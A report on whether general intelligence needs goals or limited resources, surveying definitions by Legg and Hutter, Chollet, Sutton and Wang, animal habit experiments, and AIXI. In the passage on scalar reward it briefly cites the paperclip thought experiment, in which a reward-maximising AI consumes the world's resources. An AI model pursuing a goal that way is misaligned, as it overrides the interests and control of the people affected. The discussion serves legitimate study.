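# Whether General Intelligence Requires Goals and Limited Resources

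## What the question means

General intelligence is the ability to do or learn a wide range of tasks, including unfamiliar ones. Humans are the only undisputed example, and they also want things, get hungry, can be physically harmed, and learn from the limited experience of a childhood. Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI), psychology and philosophy disagree about which of these traits are essential to intelligence and which merely accompany it in humans. Some hold that nothing becomes generally intelligent without pursuing goals. Others hold that intelligence is what a system develops when it has too little data, time or energy. A third view is that learning to predict is enough, without goals or scarcity. A fourth is that goals aren't required for general intelligence but emerge anyway as systems become more capable.

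Bakshi (2026) points out in *What General Intelligence Requires* that the field works from "a sample of one". A trait that every known general intelligence shares may be an accident of that one case. Large language models, which learn mostly by predicting text, may be a second case. Whether they are depends on the definition of general intelligence, which researchers have not agreed on.

### Breadth of success

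Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, boiled a collection of expert definitions down to one: intelligence "measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." An agent here is anything that receives observations and chooses actions. An environment is whatever it deals with, such as a game or a maze. At every step the environment also sends the agent a reward, a number between 0 and 1 that indicates how good its situation is. The agent's score is then

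$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)} \, V^{\pi}_{\mu}$$

- $\pi$ is the agent, treated purely as a rule that turns the history so far into a choice of next action.
- $\mu$ is one environment. $E$ is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
- $V^{\pi}_{\mu}$ is the total reward the agent can expect to collect in that environment.
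- $K(\mu)$ is the environment's complexity: the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes it.
- $2^{-K(\mu)}$ is the weight the environment carries. Each extra bit halves it, so a 10-bit environment counts for about a thousandth and a 20-bit one for about a millionth.
- $\Sigma$ adds up the weighted results, and $\Upsilon(\pi)$ (upsilon) is the sum, the agent's universal intelligence.

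The weights favour simple environments because Legg and Hutter regard Occam's razor, the preference for the simplest explanation that fits the data, as part of intelligence. For example, most people continue 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. A fourth-degree polynomial also fits these four numbers and gives 58 next, but people consider 10 the better answer because its rule is simpler.

Deep Blue, the IBM machine that played world-class chess, scores badly on this measure. Its expected reward in chess is very high, but chess is one complex environment with a tiny weight, and Deep Blue can do nothing else. It scores lower than a crude learner that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward and usually repeats the best one.

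No one can calculate the score exactly, since no program can compute $K$ for every environment. The weighting is also open to dispute. Legg and Hutter concede that the ranking of agents can change with the programming language used to measure complexity. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports their focus on performance across many environments but rejects their appeal to Occam's razor.

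Legg and Hutter's formula for intelligence includes reward from the start. They allow that an agent with no objective might be intelligent "in an abstract sense", but its intelligence would be unobservable and have no practical consequence. Their measure doesn't show that intelligence needs goals, because they assumed a goal when they chose to measure success.

A system could score highly on Legg and Hutter's formula without wanting anything, because reward comes from the environment and the formula places no condition on what happens inside the agent. They accept that an absurdly large look-up table of ready-made answers would count as intelligent if it performed well enough. But they resist testing a system on prediction alone, because success in the real world takes "more than an insightful spectator".

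### Efficiency in acquiring skill

Chess also serves François Chollet, an AI researcher who was then at Google, but for a different complaint. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must have a general ability to learn. The same inference fails for a machine, whose builders can "buy" skill with built-in knowledge or unlimited practice. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skill. Each task contributes, roughly,

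$$\frac{\text{skill} \times \text{generalisation difficulty}}{\text{priors} + \text{experience}}$$

and the system's intelligence is the average over a chosen range of tasks, with more weight on the tasks that matter more. Priors are whatever the system already contains, before training, that helps with the task. Experience is the relevant and new information it receives along the way; repetition of something it has already absorbed does not count.

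Chollet illustrates generalisation difficulty with a program that has to label points on a line. In training, the point at −0.75 is "false" and the point at 0.15 is "true". The shortest rule that fits is "true if above zero", but this rule fails on a test point at −0.1 whose correct label is "true". A program that stored both training points and copied the label of the nearer one would have got it right, though it would have been longer. Difficulty increases with the distance between the behaviour needed in the test and the simplest behaviour that would have sufficed in training, and a system gets no credit for a task where the two are the same.

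Chollet ties his measure to tasks that matter to people, whereas Legg and Hutter wanted a scale for any agent. Chollet says little about goals. His formal model assumes that the system aims to produce programs that score well, and he says outright that he does not try to explain why it should.

Bakshi combines the two accounts by defining general intelligence as the capacity to acquire and use competence in any domain, given enough time and information, with the emphasis on efficient acquisition. In practice, a system might still rank high for breadth and low for efficiency if it succeeded at nearly everything but only after an enormous amount of training.

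ARC-AGI-3 shows how hard the comparison has become. It is a set of unfamiliar turn-based games, without instructions or stated goals, from ARC Prize, the organisation that runs the benchmarks descended from Chollet's paper. When it published the games in March 2026, ARC Prize (2026) reported that humans scored 100% and the best AI 0.26%. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* later reported that the OpenAI model scored 62.7% when it could carry forward only its own notes, and 99.9% when it also kept its reasoning from one move to the next. In a run where it kept its reasoning, it used fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of levels. ARC Prize does not claim that Astra has general intelligence. Counting actions measures experience within the game, which is one term of Chollet's denominator. The count leaves out the other term, what the system brings to the game, which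 for Astra includes its training.

### Goals, drives, rewards and losses

Goals, drives, rewards and training losses are easily confused. In this report, a goal is an outcome that a system chooses its behaviour to achieve. A drive is a standing motive of the system's own, such as hunger or curiosity, rather than a task someone gives it. A reward is a number that a learner receives, measuring how good the result of its behaviour was. A training loss is a number that measures how wrong a model's outputs are, and training adjusts the model to reduce it.

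A loss describes the training procedure, and a model trained to reduce it does not necessarily want the loss to be low. Rewards are closer to motives but still differ from them. Legg and Hutter note that people interpret situations as good or bad internally, as when touching something hot causes pain. They leave reward in the environment partly because an agent with complete control over its own reward could give itself the maximum.

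Training by reward does not guarantee a goal either. *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior* (Bouton, 2021) describes a test psychologists use to show this in animals. A rat learns to press a lever for food pellets. Away from the lever, the experimenters then give the rat pellets and inject it with lithium chloride, which makes it ill, until it develops an aversion to the pellets. Then they return it to the lever and count how often it presses. A control group gets the same pellets and injections, but on different days, so that no aversion forms.

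No food arrives during the final test, so the rat cannot learn there that pressing now brings something disgusting. If it presses less than the controls, it must be combining two things it learned separately, that the lever brings pellets and that pellets are bad. Its pressing was therefore goal-directed. A rat that was also trained with reward but keeps pressing for food it would refuse is acting from habit.

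Adams and Dickinson first reported the effect in 1981, in hungry rats, according to *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain* (Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson, 2005). Long practice tends to turn goal-directed lever pressing into habit, but practice is not all that matters. Bouton reports that rats with constant access to a lever can form a habit in about 360 rewarded presses. When pressing was rewarded only during a 30-second tone, and only in about half of the tones, rats were still goal-directed after roughly 1,054 rewarded presses. Rats that could reliably earn a pellet in every tone did form the habit. Bouton's explanation is that animals stop attending to what they are doing once the reward becomes predictable.

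*Hierarchical Action Control* says that a goal-directed action should respond to changes in what it causes, as well as to changes in the outcome's value. Manusky, Green and colleagues (2026) tested both conditions in *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice*. They trained 27 mice to press a lever for a flavoured drink, giving some two days on the final training schedule and others, the overtrained group, seven. When the experimenters devalued the drink by letting the mice have their fill of it beforehand, the briefly trained mice pressed less but the overtrained mice did not. The experimenters then delivered the drink automatically every 20 seconds and restarted the timer at each press, so that pressing only delayed the drink. The overtrained mice pressed more than the others and got fewer drinks.

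A failed test is harder to interpret than a passed one. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, warn that if the devaluation is too weak, researchers will mistake goal-directed actions for habits, since the subject still wants the outcome. In some experiments that Balleine and colleagues describe, rats pressed the lever less only after they had tasted the sugar again and found that they now disliked it. Tests of AI agents, meaning systems that act over many steps, have a similar problem. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) cautions that an agent that consistently fails to reach a goal may lack the capability rather than the goal.

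### Kinds of limit

"Limited resources" covers several different shortages. Chollet concentrates on information, meaning how much prior knowledge and experience a learner uses up, and then lists other economies one might care about:

- computation spent on learning a skill
- computation spent on using it afterwards
- time taken to produce a working solution
- energy
- risk, since gathering experience can be dangerous to the learner

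Memory can also be scarce. A system may lack one resource and have plenty of the others. One running in a data centre may have abundant text and electricity but have to answer within a second. An animal with hours to spare may get only one chance to escape a predator.

Every physical machine has some limit on all of these resources, so the claim that intelligence needs limits doesn't rule out any machine that could be built. The claim becomes informative when it is about tight limits or a particular kind of limit. Legg and Hutter leave computation out of their measure of intelligence, and no computer could run the agent that scores highest on it, Hutter's theoretical AIXI. But they say their measure does test how quickly an agent learns from data.

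### How a language model learns

The systems at the centre of the dispute go through two kinds of training, which Schulz and Scheuber (2026) describe in *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* In pretraining, a model predicts the next word across a large part of all the text people have published. The loss, a measure of its error, is high when the model gave the actual next word a low probability. After each batch of text, the training procedure slightly adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to reduce the loss. In reinforcement learning, which comes afterwards, the model produces its own outputs, each output receives a score (the reward), and training makes the higher-scoring kind more likely. An episode can run to many steps in a software environment, with the reward depending on how the whole attempt turned out. In-context learning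 is not training in this sense, because it leaves the weights unchanged. If the input contains a few worked examples in an invented code, the model may decode the next message correctly, but it does not keep that skill in a new conversation without the examples.

A model that has only been pretrained was trained with a prediction loss and no reward. The models that people use have usually been trained with both, so their abilities are not straightforward evidence of what training on prediction alone can produce.

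### Four senses of "needed"

Much of the disagreement is about the word "needed", which can mean at least four things here.

Intelligence may require goals or limited resources by definition. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, called intelligence "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world", and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, has adopted that definition. Pei Wang builds limits into his definition of intelligence, which is adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources. No experiment can refute a definition, so we can only ask whether it picks out the thing people were arguing about. If a system did everything a scientist does but failed the definition, that would be a reason to change the definition.

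A different claim is that general intelligence could not arise without goals or limits. This claim is about causes, and a single clear counterexample would refute it. Evidence from humans cannot establish it, because people have goals, limits and bodies all at once. Bakshi tries to deal with this by counting something as a requirement only if no system, human or not, could be general without it. That is the right condition, but it is hard to show by looking at humans that anything meets it.

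A more modest claim is that a system needs goals or limited resources to learn efficiently. Researchers can test this by comparing how much data learners use with and without one of these. On Chollet's account, this evidence bears directly on how intelligent a system is, while on Legg and Hutter's it matters only to the extent that slow learning reduces reward.

Lastly, useful work may require goals in practice. A system that only answers questions might understand a great deal and still be no use for running a laboratory, where someone has to notice when a plan made days earlier has failed. This leaves open whether the goals must be the system's own, since a user can supply the task.

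The table gives the sense of "requires" that is typical of each position. Authors often use more than one sense, and some shift from one to another.

| Position | Goals | Resource limits |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence requires goals | By definition | No claim |
| Intelligence requires limited resources | No separate claim | By definition, or in weaker versions for efficient learning |
| Intelligence requires a body with needs | To arise at all, in the form of drives | To arise at all, because the body can run short or fail |
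| Prediction is enough | Not needed for intelligence to arise | Not needed for intelligence to arise |
| Goals follow from capability | In practice, for useful work; systems acquire them on the way | No claim |

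## The case that intelligence requires goals

Richard Sutton won the 2024 Turing Award for his work on learning by trial and error. He thinks language models are the wrong route to general intelligence, because they have no goals. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Richard Sutton*, an interview from September 2025, put the opposing case to him at length. Sutton's argument runs as follows:

1. Intelligence is the ability to achieve goals. Without goals, "you're just a behaving system".
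2. A goal supplies the standard by which an action is right or wrong. In reinforcement learning, the right action is the one that gets reward.
3. A model that predicts text has no such standard, because predicting a word changes nothing in the world.
4. The model can't make up for this once people are using it, because it doesn't learn when something surprises it.

He concludes that anyone who begins with a language model and hopes to add goals later is "starting in the wrong place". His argument combines a definition with claims about how current systems learn, and the two need different replies.

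### Achieving goals and having them

McCarthy put little weight on the definition that Sutton took from him. He gave it in *What is Artificial Intelligence?* (2007), a set of questions and answers for lay readers. Asked next whether there was a solid definition that didn't refer to human intelligence, he answered "Not yet", because nobody could say in general which computational procedures count as intelligent. Sutton relies on the definition much more, and said in AIhub's *What is AI?* (2021), a conversation with Stephen José Hanson, that anything with a general ability to maximise reward is intelligent "almost by definition".

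The obvious objection is that Sutton settles the question by choosing a definition that no language model could ever disprove. Chollet found no scientific consensus on any single definition of intelligence.

The argument also has a gap, because being able to achieve goals is different from having them. Sutton told Patel both that "Something is intelligent if it can achieve goals" and that "You have to have goals". A chess program that nobody has started is able to win but is not pursuing anything. A pretrained model might likewise be able to achieve many goals once someone supplies one, and McCarthy's definition would count that ability. McCarthy also did not specify whose goals they must be. Sutton calls the reward function "arbitrary", since it might be winning at chess or, for a squirrel, getting nuts.

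Sutton had earlier considered what it means to have a goal. In *The Definition of Intelligence*, Sutton (2016) asked whether a thermostat is trying to achieve anything, and borrowed the philosopher Daniel Dennett's answer that it depends on the observer. It is more useful for a resident to think of the thermostat as trying to keep the house at a certain temperature, and for someone repairing it to think about its parts. In *John McCarthy's definition of intelligence*, Sutton (2020) turned this into the criterion that a system achieves goals if it is more useful to understand it through its outcomes than through its mechanisms.

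By that criterion, nobody can tell from the training procedure alone that a language model has no goals. If a programmer best predicts a coding model's next moves by assuming that it is trying to make the tests pass, the model has a goal in Sutton's sense. His criterion is much easier to meet than the one psychologists apply to rats, which count as having a goal only if they press a lever less after coming to dislike the food it delivers. A thermostat meets Sutton's criterion from the resident's point of view, but it fails the psychologists' criterion because it would keep heating the house even if everyone there came to dislike the warmth.

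### What makes an answer right

Sutton's argument about feedback doesn't depend on the definition of intelligence. Without a goal, he told Patel, "There's no right thing to say". He concluded that a system without a goal can't have prior knowledge at all, because prior knowledge is a first guess at the truth and such a system has no truth to check its guesses against.

Patel answered that a language model does have a goal, which is to predict the next token (a word or part of a word). Sutton replied that this isn't a goal, because the model's predictions don't influence which tokens arrive.

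A small calculation shows the difference. In temporal-difference learning, one of Sutton's own inventions, the learner keeps an estimate of how much reward it can expect from each situation onwards, which researchers call the situation's value. After each action it works out an error:

$$\delta = r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)$$

- $r$ is the reward that followed the action.
- $V(s)$ is the value of the situation the learner was in, and $V(s')$ the value of the one it has reached.
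- $\gamma$ (gamma) is the discount, which makes later reward count for less than immediate reward.

If the reward is 1, the discount is 0.9, and the values are 2 before the action and 3 after it, the error is 1 + 0.9 × 3 − 2 = 1.7. Things went better than expected, so the learner raises its estimate for the earlier situation and becomes more likely to act the same way there. Sutton's example is capturing a piece in chess. The capture raises the player's estimate of winning, and that rise reinforces the move immediately, well before the game ends. He thinks the founder of a startup learns the same way from signs of progress, years before any payout.

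Suppose a language model in pretraining gives a probability of 0.25 to the word that comes next. Its loss is −ln 0.25, or about 1.39. If it had given the word a probability of 0.5, the loss would have been about 0.69.

Only the temporal-difference error depends on the consequences of the learner's action. If a different action had brought no reward and led to a situation worth 1, the error would have been 0 + 0.9 × 1 − 2 = −1.1. The language model's loss depends on its output but not on anything the output causes, because the next word in the document is the same whatever the model guesses.

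Sutton is right about that difference, but he overstates it when he says that language models have no ground truth. He told Patel that a learner building a model of the world does have ground truth, because it predicts something and then sees what happens. A language model does the same with text during pretraining. Sutton avoids this conclusion by treating each token as an action, "what they should say", but that describes a chatbot in conversation better than a model in pretraining. Pretraining does leave out feedback on the effects of the model's own behaviour, which developers can add afterwards through reinforcement learning. Using the temporal-difference formula doesn't prove that a system has a goal either, since a program that only watches chess can use it to forecast who will win.

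### Learning from surprise

Patel pointed out that a language model will readily produce a prediction of how a user will respond. Sutton objected that the model won't change if the user does something else. Patel thought that models do adjust within a conversation, as when one working on a maths problem writes out an approach, identifies it as mistaken and starts again.

Sutton had a more exact version of the objection by 2026, when he founded the company Oak Lab with his former student Khurram Javed. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, an interview from that year, he complained that a language model's weights never change once it is in use. Javed accepted that new text in the input alters what the model predicts next, but he thinks the weights must be able to change too. His example was people who lose proprioception, the internal sense of how the body is positioned. They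 can't walk at all at first, but over two or three years they learn to walk again by looking at their feet.

This rests on what Sutton and Javed call the big world hypothesis, which holds that the world is vastly more complex than any agent in it, not least because it contains other agents. No amount of training can therefore prepare a system for everything it will meet. Sutton had made the same point to Patel about new employees, who become useful by learning what their particular clients like rather than what people like on average.

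This is a good argument for learning throughout life, but not for having goals. A weather model that adjusted its weights every night after seeing the day's weather would learn from unexpected outcomes without pursuing anything. Sutton's own design for an agent includes this kind of learning. The agent has a policy for choosing actions, a value function, a perception component and a model of what follows from what. Sutton told Patel that the agent learns this model by doing things and seeing what happens, not from reward.

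Pursuing reward doesn't guarantee lifelong learning either. According to the National University of Singapore's news site, Sutton has acknowledged that most existing reinforcement learning algorithms can't learn continually. Javed blames an "algorithmic gap": a network that updates itself on one new example at a time damages what it already knew. He also mentioned an exception to the complaint about fixed weights, the coding tool Cursor, which updates its autocomplete model using large batches of data from many users. Whether a model keeps learning therefore depends on its algorithms and on how a company runs it, and we can't infer from either whether it has goals.

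### Imitation as a starting point

Patel's main proposal was to combine the two kinds of learning. Imitating human text gives a model reasonable ways of approaching a problem, so it gets some answers right, and reinforcement learning then has something to reward. He cited the models that had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad as evidence that this can produce goals, because they seemed to him to have the goal of getting the problems right.

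Sutton accepted that such a system can have the goal of finding a proof. But he considers mathematics a special case, closer to planning with known rules, whereas in the physical world a learner has to discover the consequences of its actions. This is still a large concession, because if a system that began by predicting text can acquire a goal in mathematics, then starting without goals doesn't prevent a system from acquiring them later, and the remaining disagreement is about how far the method extends.

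When Patel asked why a language model was the wrong place to start, Sutton said there was never any reason "why that has to be bad". His objection comes from the history of AI, in which, as he argued in his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson", methods built on human knowledge keep losing to general methods that improve with more computation. He suspects that researchers become too attached to the human knowledge to give it up.

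A year later he and Javed were more accommodating. Sutton told Sequoia Capital that prior knowledge and learning "should be friends", and Javed didn't object to any amount of pretraining as long as the model can keep learning afterwards. Sutton also called language models "an amazing scientific breakthrough" and estimated that the skilled use of language makes up 20 or 25 percent of intelligence. That estimate seems to conflict with his claim to Patel that a system without goals isn't intelligent, because it would give such a system up to a quarter of intelligence.

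The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab to build AI agents* reports that in June 2026 Sutton still argued that generative AI imitates well but can't evaluate its own outputs and so can't make real discoveries. At most, this argument applies to a model whose outputs nothing else checks. In mathematics, a program can check a proof, and Sutton had already accepted that a model can aim to find one.

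### Whether children imitate

Patel also defended pretraining by comparing it to childhood. He said children copy the sounds adults make before they know what the words mean. Sutton flatly disagreed. He said he sees infants wave their hands and move their eyes with no example to copy, and that squirrels learn all about their world without going to school. He added that psychologists know of basic animal learning processes for prediction and for trial and error, but not for imitation.

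Patel then brought up the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, who studies how cultures accumulate knowledge. Hunting seals in the Arctic involves making bait, finding the seal and preparing the meat so that it doesn't poison anyone. No one could reason all this out alone, so each generation has to copy its elders. Sutton accepted the account, but called such learning "a small thing on top of basic trial-and-error learning".

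Sutton and Patel were partly talking about different things. Sutton denied that children learn by supervised learning, in which a teacher provides the correct output for every input. A person's outputs are muscle movements, and as he said in 2026, no one gives us examples of how our muscles should twitch. A child who hears the word "Paris" still has to find the movements that produce it. Javed added that if he moved his mouth, tongue and vocal cords exactly as Sutton does, he would make a different sound. Patel was talking about learning by watching other people, which is compatible with Sutton's claim.

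Sutton had once made this distinction too. *Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021), which he co-wrote, distinguishes copying a teacher's recorded actions from the broader ability to learn by observation. A baby might imitate its mother's choice of food, for instance, without imitating her muscle activity. The paper calls imitation important to human and animal intelligence and says it may speed up the learning of language and motor skills. That view is more plausible than what Sutton told Patel.

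Childhood learning still involves goals. An infant trying to reproduce a sound is pursuing an outcome and can hear whether it has succeeded. The comparison with pretraining is also loose because a language model outputs words, so the text it learns from does contain examples of the correct output.

Sutton wants to explain the intelligence that humans share with other animals, whereas Patel wants to explain what only humans can do, such as reach the moon. Sutton thinks that if we understood a squirrel, we would be almost all the way to understanding human intelligence, with language "a small veneer on the surface".

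### Whether reward is enough

Silver and colleagues propose that intelligence and all its associated abilities "can be understood as subserving the maximisation of reward". A squirrel that acts only to reduce its hunger has to recognise good nuts, handle them, plan where to hide them, remember where they are, and mislead other squirrels that might steal them. In a complicated world, one simple goal therefore requires perception, motor control, planning, memory and social skill. The choice of goal may hardly matter. An agent rewarded only for collecting round pebbles might study tides, persuade people to help and found a pebble company.

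"Reward Is Enough" drew its main evidence from AlphaZero, a program that learned the board game Go with only two rewards, +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. AlphaZero discovered new opening sequences and learned to play safe when ahead, without separate training for either. Go is much simpler than the natural environment of a squirrel, another of the paper's examples, and the paper presented the step from one to the other as a conjecture. It offered no guarantee about how much experience a learner would need. Hanson objected that the paper left out how an agent builds internal models, and Sutton replied in AIhub that reward is enough to specify the problem, which is different from solving it.

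Even if maximising reward always produced intelligence, it might not be necessary, because something else might produce intelligence too. Silver and colleagues considered prediction as an alternative but rejected it because it provides no principle for choosing actions. They wrote that prediction therefore can't be enough on its own for "goal-oriented intelligence", but the adjective "goal-oriented" makes that claim nearly true by definition.

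"Reward Is Enough" makes a better argument about the limits of recorded data. A large collection of recordings of squirrels gathering nuts is unlikely to show anyone how to build a nut harvester. A learner that acts for itself can find behaviour that no one has recorded, and can test its knowledge where it is weakest. This is a reason to expect a system to learn more from the consequences of its actions than from records. How much more depends on how well it can generalise from the records, which has to be determined by experiment.

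In *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021), Vamplew, Smith and colleagues accept that intelligence maximises reward but deny that a single number can represent that reward. Silver and colleagues had said that one number can stand for a weighted combination of objectives. But suppose an animal can choose between 10 units of food and no safety, 10 units of safety and no food, or 4 of each. With any weights that add up to 1, one of the extreme options scores at least 5 and the balanced one scores 4. An animal that maximised a weighted sum would therefore never choose the balanced option, even if it were the only one the animal could survive on.

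The balanced option would score highest under a different formula, such as one that counts only the lower of the two amounts, and the result would still be a single number. Vamplew and colleagues give other cases that are harder to fix by changing the formula. Some preferences are strictly ordered, so that no amount of one good makes up for any loss of another. Pain needs an immediate response, while hunger can wait for hours or days. An agent that has only seen a total can't easily adapt when its priorities change, whereas one that has kept separate scores for food and safety can adapt almost at once.

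They concede that a single reward is enough for knowledge, learning and imitation. They also accept that an agent with one reward might develop several internal ones, much as evolution, which selects only for reproduction, produced animals that get hungry, thirsty and lonely. Their remaining objection is about safety, and they compare the pebble collector to the thought experiment in which an AI told to make paperclips uses up the whole world to do it. That is a reason not to build such a system, but it doesn't show that the system would be unintelligent. If their objections are right, intelligence needs several goals, so they don't support the view that it needs none.

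Silver and Sutton turned the thesis into a research programme in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025). They want agents that learn over long streams of experience instead of short exchanges, act on their surroundings by means other than conversation, get their rewards from what happens there instead of from human judgement, and reason in ways that aren't solely human. TechTalks' *Are we at the cusp of a new era for artificial intelligence?* (2025) quotes a forecast that experience will "ultimately dwarf the scale of human data used in today's systems".

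Silver is now testing the purest version of the idea that reward is enough. He left Google DeepMind in January 2026 to found Ineffable Intelligence (Fortune, 2026). *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, which Huang and Lin wrote for the venture capital firm that invested in the company, describes its planned "superlearner" as having "No pre-training. No imitation." If the superlearner works, it will be strong evidence that reward is enough, even without human data. It would not show that goals are necessary, because a system that reached the same abilities by prediction alone would still be a counterexample.

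## The case that intelligence requires limited resources

Pei Wang, a computer scientist at Temple University, includes limited resources in his definition of intelligence, much as Sutton includes goals. *On Defining Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, 2019) defines intelligence as "adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources". Wang started from a contrast between programs and minds. A programmer writes a sorting program to do one thing in a predetermined, correct way. But people rarely have a method that guarantees the right answer, or the time to apply it, so they do their best with what they have.

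### Finite, real-time and open

Wang defines sufficient knowledge and resources relative to a given problem. A system has sufficient knowledge if it knows a procedure that solves the problem perfectly, and sufficient resources if it can run that procedure. He wants systems that can work when they lack either, and he sets three conditions.

Wang says the system must be finite. Every machine has limited memory and time, but he means that the system must also manage them itself. His online book *A General Theory of Intelligence* gives the example of a computer that doesn't do this. When the disk is too full to save a file, the user has to decide what to delete.

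The system must work in real time. New tasks can arrive while it is working on others, and an answer loses value the longer it takes. An ordinary algorithm that needs 3 seconds produces no answer if it is stopped after 2, and no better answer if it is given 7.

An intelligent system must also be open to any information or task in a form it can process, including facts that contradict its beliefs and tasks beyond its current skills.

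"Insufficient" is therefore a stronger word than "limited". A pocket calculator has very little memory, but it accepts only sums it can do, so its memory is always sufficient. Wang makes a similar point about bounded rationality, the economist Herbert Simon's account of how people decide without considering everything. Simon's decision-makers are finite, but they don't have to work in real time or accept unfamiliar tasks.

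The other half of the definition is adaptation. For Wang, a system adapts if it tries to adjust within its own lifetime, whether or not it succeeds. A shopkeeper who orders umbrellas after a wet month has adapted, even if the next month is dry and she loses money. The opposite of intelligence is a fixed ability, which Wang calls instinct in animals and computation in computers. A fixed ability is often better when conditions hardly change, because it is simpler and more efficient. Intelligence is useful when conditions change more than that but not chaotically, since neither it nor a fixed ability works in chaos.

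On Wang's definition, a solved problem no longer needs intelligence. AI researchers often complain that people stop calling something AI once a computer can do it, and Wang thinks those people are right. Awkwardly, the definition also implies that a doctor who recognises a rash at once, having seen it a thousand times, needs the least intelligence for the work her colleagues most admire, because her knowledge is nearly sufficient. *Defining Artificial Intelligence*, a published reply to Wang, suggests giving success at tasks a slightly larger role, partly because that is closer to how we use the word "intelligence" for animals and human experts.

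Wang used his definition to guide the design of NARS, a reasoning system that gives each task a priority and divides its time accordingly. If someone asks it the same question twice, it may reason differently the second time because other tasks are then competing for its time. Wang says that forgetting and attention both result from this division of time, with no separate program for either, and that NARS reproduces several well-known human biases. This gives some support to his view that these traits result from reasoning with limited time and knowledge.

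### An agent with unlimited computation

Marcus Hutter went to the other extreme. His theoretical agent AIXI has no limit on computation at all, and it chooses its action at step $k$ by this rule:

$$a_k = \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{o_k r_k} \cdots \max_{a_m} \sum_{o_m r_m} \left[ r_k + \cdots + r_m \right] \sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_1 \ldots a_m)\,=\,o_1 r_1 \ldots o_m r_m} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

- $a$, $o$ and $r$ are the action, observation and reward at each step. The present step is $k$ and the last one is $m$.
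- $q$ is a program that might be producing everything AIXI sees, and $U$ is the computer that runs it.
- The condition under the last sum admits only programs that would produce exactly these observations and rewards in response to these actions. This rules out every program that disagrees with what has happened so far.
- $\ell(q)$ is the program's length in bits, so each extra bit halves its weight.
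- The square brackets contain the total reward from now until the end.
- The alternating $\max$ and $\Sigma$ are the planning. At each future step AIXI assumes that it will take the best action, averages over what might come back, and then does the same for the next step.

Suppose that only two programs fit AIXI's experience, one 10 bits long and one 12 bits long, and that it has one move remaining. The shorter program has four times the weight of the longer one, so their weights are 0.8 and 0.2. Going left earns 1 if the shorter program is correct and nothing otherwise. Going right earns 3 if the longer program is correct and nothing otherwise. Left is therefore worth 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 and right 0.2 × 3 = 0.6, so AIXI goes left. If the reward on the right were 5, it would go right. The full rule does this calculation with every possible program and every sequence of future events.

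Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, argued that AIXI is "the most intelligent unbiased agent possible". In *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Hutter (2012) based this description on AIXI getting the highest possible score on the universal intelligence measure. The theorems about AIXI are stronger evidence than this score, because Legg and Hutter derived the measure from an earlier ranking that Hutter had constructed to reflect AIXI's equations. The theorems show that AIXI's performance converges to the optimum in every environment where a general agent could achieve this. Programs that approximate AIXI have also learned tic-tac-toe, Pac-Man and a simple form of poker by trial and error, without knowing the rules. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), which Legg and Hutter co-wrote, still treats universal AI as the endpoint of the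 continuum of machine intelligence.

Wang argues that AIXI isn't intelligent at all. He says people don't usually admire someone for solving a problem by trying every possibility and picking the best. AIXI basically does this, so it has no need to decide what to ignore.

Legg and Hutter had already replied to definitions like Wang's. They argued that a definition of intelligence doesn't need to mention limited resources if those limits are unavoidable, and shouldn't mention them if they are avoidable. If someone discovered a vastly more powerful kind of computer, it would be odd to deny that the resulting machines were intelligent merely because they had resources to spare. They add that we wouldn't consider a rat with human abilities more intelligent than a human just because its brain was smaller.

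The powerful computer is a better objection to Wang than the rat, because he doesn't score systems by ability per gram of brain. Wang answers in his book that systems with limited and unlimited resources have "fundamentally different properties", and that a limited system doesn't necessarily become more like an unlimited one as it gets more resources. This is plausible, since a system that has to choose what to forget needs machinery that AIXI lacks. But it shows only that the two kinds of system are different, and Wang says he isn't calling Legg and Hutter's definition wrong.

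AIXI also challenges Wang's claim that a system needs to adapt only when its knowledge and resources are insufficient. It has unlimited computation, but it still has to learn because it starts without knowing which environment it is in. Missing information is therefore enough to make learning necessary. Limited computation creates a separate need for shortcuts.

The critics are right that AIXI is a poor model for anyone who wants to build an intelligent machine. *Resource-Bounded Machines are Motivated to be Effective, Efficient, and Curious* (Steunebrink, Koutník and colleagues, 2013) points out that AIXI can't make a single decision in our universe, and that even its computable variant is too slow to make timely ones. AIXI also gives more weight to environments that a shorter program can describe, but *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) observes that an environment with a short description can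 still take enormous computation to predict.

Even with unlimited computation, AIXI may not consider the correct hypothesis about its environment. According to *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), AIXI considers only environments that are, in a technical sense, computable, and AIXI itself is not. If two AIXI agents interacted, each one's hypotheses would leave out its actual environment, because that environment contains the other agent.

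### Three human limits

A more modest argument is that limits explain the features of human intelligence. In *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations*, Griffiths (2020) names three such limits, which are people's limited time, computation and communication.

Limited time limits the data a person can learn from. Even a whole lifetime provides less than a million hours of experience, and people had to learn to recognise dangers such as tigers from a few examples, because they wouldn't have survived thousands of encounters. A company training a machine can often get more data, but a person has to rely on good inductive biases, meaning everything apart from the data that influences what a learner concludes. The length of a life also determines how long it makes sense to explore, since information is more useful when there are more chances left to use it. This would explain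 why children explore and adults rely more on what they know.

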